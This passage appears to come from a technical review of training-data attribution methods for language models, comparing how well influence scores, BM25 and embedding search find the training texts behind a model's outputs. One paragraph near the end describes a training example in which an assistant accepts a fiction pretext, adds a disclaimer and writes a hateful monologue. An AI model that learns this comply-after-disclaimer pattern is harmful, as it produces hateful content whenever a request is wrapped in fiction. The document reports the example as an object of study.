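Cosine similarity between full gradients, without a Hessian, passed with 99.3% accuracy. There were few failures, and several were caused by faults in the test. In one, GPT-4o-mini translated a German sentence instead of rephrasing the request to translate it. Reading the failed cases can therefore help show whether the method or the test is at fault.

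A second version of the test was closer to real use. The fine-tuned model wrote its own response to the paraphrased prompt, and the method again had to find the original example. Accuracy fell to 21.8%, which is within the range of chance for 988 queries. The team raised it to about 36% by using the gradients of only a few parts of the model. However, they selected those parts based on accuracy on the same queries, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

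Failing the second version is harder to interpret. These 988 examples were a small part of the fine-tuning data, and the model's answer may have come from other examples or from pretraining. In that case, a good method should rank something other than the original first. Failing the first version is much stronger evidence of a fault. Even so, a method with unnormalised scores can fail it without being faulty, because an outlier with a huge gradient may really have more influence than the original. If such a method fails, a tester should repeat the test with normalised scores before concluding that the method doesn't work.

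Five candidates are also very few. If accuracy is 99.3% with four wrong candidates, each wrong candidate beats the original about 0.18% of the time, assuming their chances are independent. With 1,000 equally difficult candidates, accuracy would fall to about 17%. Most of the extra texts in a real search would be easier to reject, because BM25 had already picked the most similar ones, but there may be millions of them.

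A stricter version would search the whole pool and count how often the original ranks first and how often it ranks in the top ten. Any near-copies of the original in the pool should also count as correct. The same test should be run on BM25, which will match many paraphrases to their originals through shared words, and on a copy of the model with random parameters. If that copy finds the originals as often as the trained model does, the test has measured only similarity between texts, not what the model learned from them.

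## Whether resemblance tracks influence

A test of whether a method can find the original of a paraphrase assumes that the original affects the model's response. Most resemblance checks similarly assume both that a training text resembling the query probably affected the response and that a text that affected the response probably resembles the query.

If influential texts often resemble a query, it doesn't follow that texts resembling the query are often influential, or vice versa. Suppose 1,000 texts in a corpus resemble a query, 100 texts influenced it, and 50 texts did both. Half of the influential texts resemble the query, but only one in twenty of the texts that resemble it is influential.

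Someone who trusts a list because its texts look relevant assumes that data similar to the model's output is influential. Rejecting a list because its texts look irrelevant requires the converse assumption, that influential data is similar to the output.

### The case for resemblance

The link between resemblance and influence is clearest for an exact copy of the query. The copy has the same gradient g as the query, so its influence score is gᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g, which is positive unless the gradient is zero. If a method scales the gradients to unit length, the copy scores 1, the highest possible. Small changes to a text usually change its gradient only a little, so close paraphrases should score well too. This fits the paraphrase test, in which gradient cosine found 99.3% of the originals among five candidates.

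Retraining experiments show that similar texts also matter in practice as a group, but they don't show that any single text does. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence with a reflexive pronoun such as "himself" from a corpus of 5.6 billion tokens and trained a new model on the rest. The new model chose the right reflexive 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 75.0% for a model trained on the full corpus. They also cite two 2026 studies in which removing or anonymising mentions of an entity made models worse at learning facts about it.

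Comparisons between attribution methods also support the idea that resemblance tracks influence. Chang and colleagues measured how well several methods found texts that state a queried fact, and how much the retrieved texts changed the model in a tail-patch test. The methods searched 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, and an average of 2.5 sentences stated each fact. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, across queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first fact-stating text. It is 1 if that text always ranks first and 0.1 if it always ranks tenth.

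| Method | MRR | Queries with a fact-stating text in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.620 | 79.4% | +0.31 |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | +0.41 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | +0.90 |
| Gradient cosine with curvature, as in LoGra | 0.290 | 39.9% | +0.85 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | 35.8% | +0.65 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 11.4% | +0.35 |
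| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.1% | −0.02 |

The five gradient-based methods in the table rank in the same order by MRR as by change in probability. When two variants not in the table are included, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.89. A developer who chose among these seven methods by reading their top-ranked texts would probably have chosen one whose texts also changed the model most.

*LoRIF* found the same pattern in larger models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated the top-ranked training text for 1,000 queries from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF's texts averaged 3.04 and LoGra's 2.49, and LoRIF also had the higher tail-patch score. On Apertus-70B, Claude rated 16% of LoRIF's texts completely irrelevant, compared with 41% of LoGra's. LoRIF kept 64 times as many gradient entries as LoGra in each comparison, so LoGra's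 coarser projection probably made its top-ranked texts both less relevant and less influential.

### Similar texts that change the model little

The pattern is much weaker when the comparison includes methods that search for similar texts directly. Adding two such methods, BM25 and Gecko, to the seven gradient-based methods lowers the rank correlation from 0.89 to 0.23.

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) made the first large comparison of this kind in *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned a language model on facts it did not already know, then tried to find the training examples that stated those facts. Sindlinger and colleagues report that BM25 did better than both TracIn, an influence method, and a search by embeddings. If those examples are the right answers, BM25 is the better attribution method.

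Chang and colleagues questioned that standard by also measuring the texts' effect on the model. BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but TrackStar's top ten raised the answer's probability 2.2 times as much. The same pattern held in a search of the whole pretraining corpus of 365 million passages, where BM25 had the higher MRR (0.687 against 0.338) but TrackStar raised the probability more (2.11 points against 0.83). A language model decided which passages stated a fact, and a manual check of 200 passages found error rates of 13% and 11%, too low to explain the difference.

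In the tail-patch test, the sentences that the dataset lists as stating each fact raised the probability by 0.52 points on average. TrackStar's ten texts raised it by an average of 0.90 points, and its top three by about 1.4. The top three are the closer comparison because most facts have only two or three listed sentences. Even a perfect search for fact-stating sentences would therefore have chosen texts with less effect than TrackStar's.

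The test favours TrackStar in one respect, because TrackStar selects texts by their gradients at the final model and a tail-patch step follows those same gradients. Both can therefore miss a text that mattered early in training. The result is good evidence that similar texts often have little effect on the finished model, but weaker evidence that the model learned nothing from them.

*LoRIF* makes a similar comparison on OLMo-3-7B, with representation similarity as the text search.

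| Method | Judged relevance of the top-ranked text (1 to 5) | Tail-patch score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 2.83 | 0.14 |
| LoGra | 2.49 | 0.55 |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.99 |

The judge found texts from representation similarity more relevant than LoGra's, but they had about a quarter of the effect. Choosing between the two methods by relevance would therefore favor the one whose texts changed the model less. The relevance scores cover only the first text on each list, whereas the tail-patch score covers several. The paper describes its judging procedure only for LoRIF and LoGra, so it is unclear whether the judge saw the texts from representation similarity under the same conditions. In retraining tests on GPT-2, which don't rely on final-model gradients, representation similarity had an LDS of just 0.010, which supports the same conclusion.

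A training text can also resemble a query but have little influence because of its word order. Grosse and colleagues found that influence fell to nearly zero when a training text gave the key phrases in the opposite order. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so to complete "The capital of Poland is", it must predict "Warsaw" from "Poland". A text with "Poland" before "Warsaw" trains that prediction, while "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" trains the reverse. BM25 gives both orders the same score, and most human raters would consider them equally relevant.

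A training text can state a fact without being necessary for the model's answer. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and found that it knew 659 of the facts they tested. They then removed every sentence in which they could detect both entities of a known fact, such as a city and its country. For entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that named only one. A model trained on the remaining text still knew 398 of the 659 facts, or 60%. Some of these facts may have remained in the text under unusual names that the search missed, and the model may have guessed others from general associations, such as a surname that suggests a nationality.

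### A test with a known cause

All the comparisons above start with texts that a method retrieved. Sindlinger and colleagues instead start with data they know to matter, and check whether influence methods find it:

1. Choose a target, which is either a grammatical pattern or a fact, and find all the sentences in the corpus that contain it.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences.
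3. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Rank about 5 million training sentences by their influence on each remaining query, and count how many of the top ten contain the target.

Each grammatical query pairs a correct sentence with a wrong one that differs by a word or two. The main experiments rank training sentences by the influence contrast, which is the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on the wrong one. The subtraction cancels any effect a training sentence has equally on both.

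The team trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The table gives the results for the largest training set. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, and all three methods use projected gradients scaled to unit length.

| Pattern | Correct and wrong sentence | Accuracy with and without the pattern in training | Queries kept | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
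| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1%, 91.3% | 69 | 85.5% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation or a question | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0%, 54.0% | 33 | 50.9% | 45.2% | 34.5% |
| Word order in "which" questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7%, 44.5% | 191 | 50.4% | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0%, 49.9% | 354 | 30.3% | 20.1% | 11.9% |

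For quantifiers, nearly nine of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained the pattern, but for reflexives only three did. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, matched the best influence method on "which" questions, and did worse on the other two patterns and on facts.

BM25's perfect score is weak evidence about causes, because the test's design almost guarantees it. BM25 adds up a score for each query word, so in the contrast between "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" every word cancels except "himself" and "herself". It therefore ranks sentences that contain "himself" first. The team had found reflexive sentences by searching for such words, so all of these sentences count as successes.

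K-FAC's 30% success rate is harder to explain. Removing the reflexive sentences made the model fail on these queries, so as a group they contributed to its success. But an influence score estimates the effect of one sentence, which may be tiny if thousands of others also contain "himself". An unusual sentence of another kind could have a larger effect. The low rate could therefore mean that K-FAC's scores are wrong, or that reflexive sentences have a large effect together but little individually. To distinguish these explanations, one could remove batches of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences and equally large batches of reflexive sentences, retraining after each removal.

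The figure also depends on how the team decided which queries the model had learned. They added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each sentence, which favours sentences with fewer tokens, and their tokenizer splits "himself" in two. When they divided the sum by length, 222 reflexive queries remained and K-FAC's success rate rose to 46.2%. For "which" questions, the automatic search for the pattern was unreliable. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences it found had the pattern, and it missed 38% of the sentences that had it. All the results come from a single seed.

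For facts, sentences naming both entities filled 35% of the best method's top-ten places for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 26% for the Wikipedia model. Both figures are far above chance, because such sentences are a tiny share of the data. They probably still understate how well the methods worked. The team removed many sentences that name only one of the entities, but counted such sentences as failures when a method retrieved them. Some of the queries may also not have depended on the removed data. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts after the removal but gained 158 others. The multiple-choice format explains some of the gains, because a model trained on less text about Warsaw is less likely to choose it wrongly in questions about other capitals. If random variation between training runs caused the other gains, it probably caused many of the losses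 too.

The reflexive results at smaller scale suggest that top-ranked training sentences can resemble a model's output without having influenced it much. With 68 million training tokens, removing the reflexive sentences slightly raised accuracy, from 58.1% to 61.7%, so there is little sign that the model had learned the pattern from them. Yet the influence methods ranked reflexive sentences near the top more often than with 5.6 billion tokens, where removing them lowered accuracy by 25 points.

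Methods with similar success rates can also rank training data differently. Sindlinger and colleagues compared several ways of applying K-FAC and EK-FAC on 16 query pairs per pattern. Scores that used the query batching of Grosse and colleagues had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with scores that used projected gradients. Yet the share of top-ten sentences with the pattern was never more than 6 percentage points below that of the best variant, so the rankings would have looked nearly equivalent to someone who checked only for the pattern.

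The influence contrast also makes the task easier than ordinary attribution, because it uses a matched wrong sentence, which someone trying to explain one response usually doesn't have. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well as the contrast for quantifiers, "which" questions and facts, but it found far fewer sentences with the pattern for reflexives and words such as "anymore".

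### What the other top-ranked texts shared with the query

Most of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences that lacked the exact grammatical pattern still contained part of it. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but links "boy" with a masculine pronoun. For "I'm not playing anymore", some retrieved sentences had only the negation, and others had only "anymore" or a similar word. A rater looking only for the full pattern would call all of these irrelevant.

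The successful matches often repeated the query's exact word. At 5.6 billion tokens, 96% of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC retrieved contained the same reflexive as the query. For "anymore" and similar words, the figure was 79%, and another 17% contained a different word of the same kind.

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues sorted K-FAC's top ten sentences from the Wikipedia model into overlapping groups:

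| What the sentence contained | Share of top-ten sentences |
|---|---|
| Both entities, such as Paris and France | 19% |
| Only one of the two entities | 66% |
| No finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." | 22% |

They attribute the verbless fragments to unit-length scaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Other retrieved sentences matched the relation but not the entities. For example, a query about the capital of France might retrieve a sentence about the capital of Germany.

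TrackStar's results on the full pretraining corpus were similar. For facts mentioned 100 to 1,000 times in that corpus, Chang and colleagues found that close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% contained at least part of one entity's name. Their published examples show that a partial match can involve very little overlap. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top-ranked passage was about a political scientist whose first name is also Alemayehu. For the claim that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top-ranked passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

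A first name can be a reasonable clue to a nationality, so such a text may have influenced the answer. But irrelevant texts meet a looser standard for a match more often. When the answer is "English", for example, many random web pages contain the word, so a tester should report the rate of partial matches among random texts as well as among the top-ranked ones.

The passages retrieved for wrong answers were less similar to the model's output but sometimes more useful. Chang and colleagues took 1,592 queries that the model got wrong and searched for passages that influenced its answers. For 28.5% of these queries, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer, and many of the supposed errors turned out to be valid alternatives. For example, the dataset listed Victoria Park as being in Australia, while the top-ranked passage described a park of that name in London. Reading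 the passages revealed a fault in the evaluation, whether or not they were the main cause of the model's answers.

### Larger models and more abstract matches

If larger models generalise more, the texts that influence them may look less like the query. Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential texts for small models often shared only words with the query, while those for large models more often shared its theme. Sindlinger and colleagues' results for reflexives are consistent with this. As training data and model size increased, K-FAC's top ten contained fewer reflexives and more related constructions.

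Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and with further training, so its top-ranked texts became more likely to state the fact. They suggest that more capable models rely more on texts that state facts. The rise might instead come from influence estimates being more accurate for better-trained models, with no change in what the models rely on.

These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of similarity. A passage that states a fact in new words shares little vocabulary with the query but gives strong factual support. As models grow, influence may track shared wording less closely and shared meaning more closely. Rating wording and factual support separately could detect this change, but measuring overlap with BM25 could not.

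The choice of standard matters even more for reasoning. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. According to a summary by Sindlinger and colleagues, documents that supported the answer to a factual question were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. The main conclusion about reasoning, as stated in the paper's title, is that the model draws on procedural knowledge, meaning texts that show how to carry out a type of task.

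A worked solution for the slope of one line could help a model find the slope of another, even if the two problems have different numbers and answers. A rater who looked for the answer in the training text would reject it, and BM25 might rank it below a page that happened to contain the same numbers as the query. For reasoning queries, raters need to judge whether a text demonstrates the procedure the query requires.

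### When format is the cause

Influence methods sometimes retrieve texts that share the query's form and little else. Chang and colleagues found that the same texts appeared for many factual queries, and that most of these texts resembled the query template in wording. In one case, the model wrongly gave English as the language of the word "Présent". The third-ranked passage was a web page that repeated the notice "Sorry, this entry is only available in" followed by lists of languages.

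It is tempting to call such matches errors, but format can be a real cause of an output. To answer a question about a country, a model has to produce the name of a country and also choose the right one:

P(answer) = P(some country name) × P(this country, given a country name)

Suppose the two factors are 0.5 and 0.2, so the answer has a probability of 0.10. A training text with the right format might raise the first factor to 0.6 and the answer's probability to 0.12. A text that states the fact might raise the second factor to 0.22 and the answer's probability to 0.11. The format text has twice the effect, so an accurate influence method should rank it first, even though it contains nothing about the country in question.

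The influence contrast, which measures influence on the difference between two answers' log-probabilities, removes this kind of effect. A text that only makes country names more likely raises the probabilities of "France" and "Germany" by the same factor, so it has no influence on the difference. A user who wants to know why the model answered "France" and not "Germany" should therefore use the contrast. A user who wants to know why the model named a country at all should not, because the contrast would remove the relevant texts.

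Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change the query in another way, by attributing a measure of the concept the user cares about instead of the loss on a response. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the ordinary loss retrieved training examples tied to generic concepts in the query, while the concept-based measure recovered the target trait more directly. If someone wants to know why a response is hostile, the loss on its full text also depends on its subject, grammar and length. Texts that match those features may be correct results for the loss, even though the user was asking only about the hostility.

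Not every format match reflects a real cause, though. TrackStar reduces the weight of about 1,000 of 65,000 gradient directions, including those that encode the template. With this correction, the tail-patch score rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.90, and the MRR rose from 0.295 to 0.365. The tail-patch score should have fallen if the template texts had been strong causes of the answers, so the template matches in this experiment seem to have been mostly noise.

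*LoRIF* describes a case in which the shared feature may be a type of behaviour. The paper selected training examples that both LoRIF and LoGra ranked first for many of OLMo-3-7B's responses but that representation similarity didn't retrieve. In one, a user asks for a hateful monologue under the pretext of fiction, and the assistant adds a disclaimer and then complies. This example influenced responses to queries that included a request to write about the psychological effects of verbal abuse and an analysis of a legal case about negligence. Representation similarity retrieved texts closer in topic to these queries but with much lower tail-patch scores. The paper suggests that the model had learned to note a concern, add a disclaimer and answer anyway.

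This explanation is plausible but untested. A text that ranks first for many unrelated queries may also be an outlier, and agreement between LoRIF and LoGra is only weak evidence against this because both use projected gradients from the same model. The paper suggests replacing such responses with refusals and measuring the model's behaviour again. A quicker first step would be to write two altered versions of the example, one that keeps the disclaimer and the compliance but changes the subject, and one that keeps the subject but has the assistant refuse. If only the version that keeps the behaviour raises the probability of the original responses in a tail-patch test, the behaviour is more likely than the subject to be the cause.

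### Sorting retrieved texts by resemblance and effect

Once a tester has rated a text for resemblance and measured its effect, by removal or by a tail-patch step, they can place the text in one of the four cells below. The podcast announcement is placed provisionally, because Chang and colleagues judged the announcement irrelevant from its content.

| | Influential | Not influential |
|---|---|---|
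| **Similar to the query** | Sentences with quantifiers after "there", for the 69 quantifier queries that the model got right when it trained on such sentences and wrong when it trained without them. **Diagnosis:** the model probably learned the pattern from these sentences as a group, so the credit belongs to the group and not to the top-ranked sentence alone. | Texts close in topic to OLMo's response about verbal abuse, which had low tail-patch scores. **Diagnosis:** the model may have learned the content elsewhere, or so early that the gradients are now small. Check for near-copies and repeat the test on an earlier checkpoint. |
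| **Not similar to the query** | The example in which an assistant adds a disclaimer and then complies, for the same response about verbal abuse. **Diagnosis:** the shared feature may be a behaviour, a format or a procedure. Change one feature of the text at a time and measure the effect again. | An announcement for a podcast about comics, which TrackStar ranked first for the claim that Cadillac was formed in Detroit. **Diagnosis:** the score is probably wrong. Look for an unusually large gradient, repetitive text or a projection that is too coarse. |
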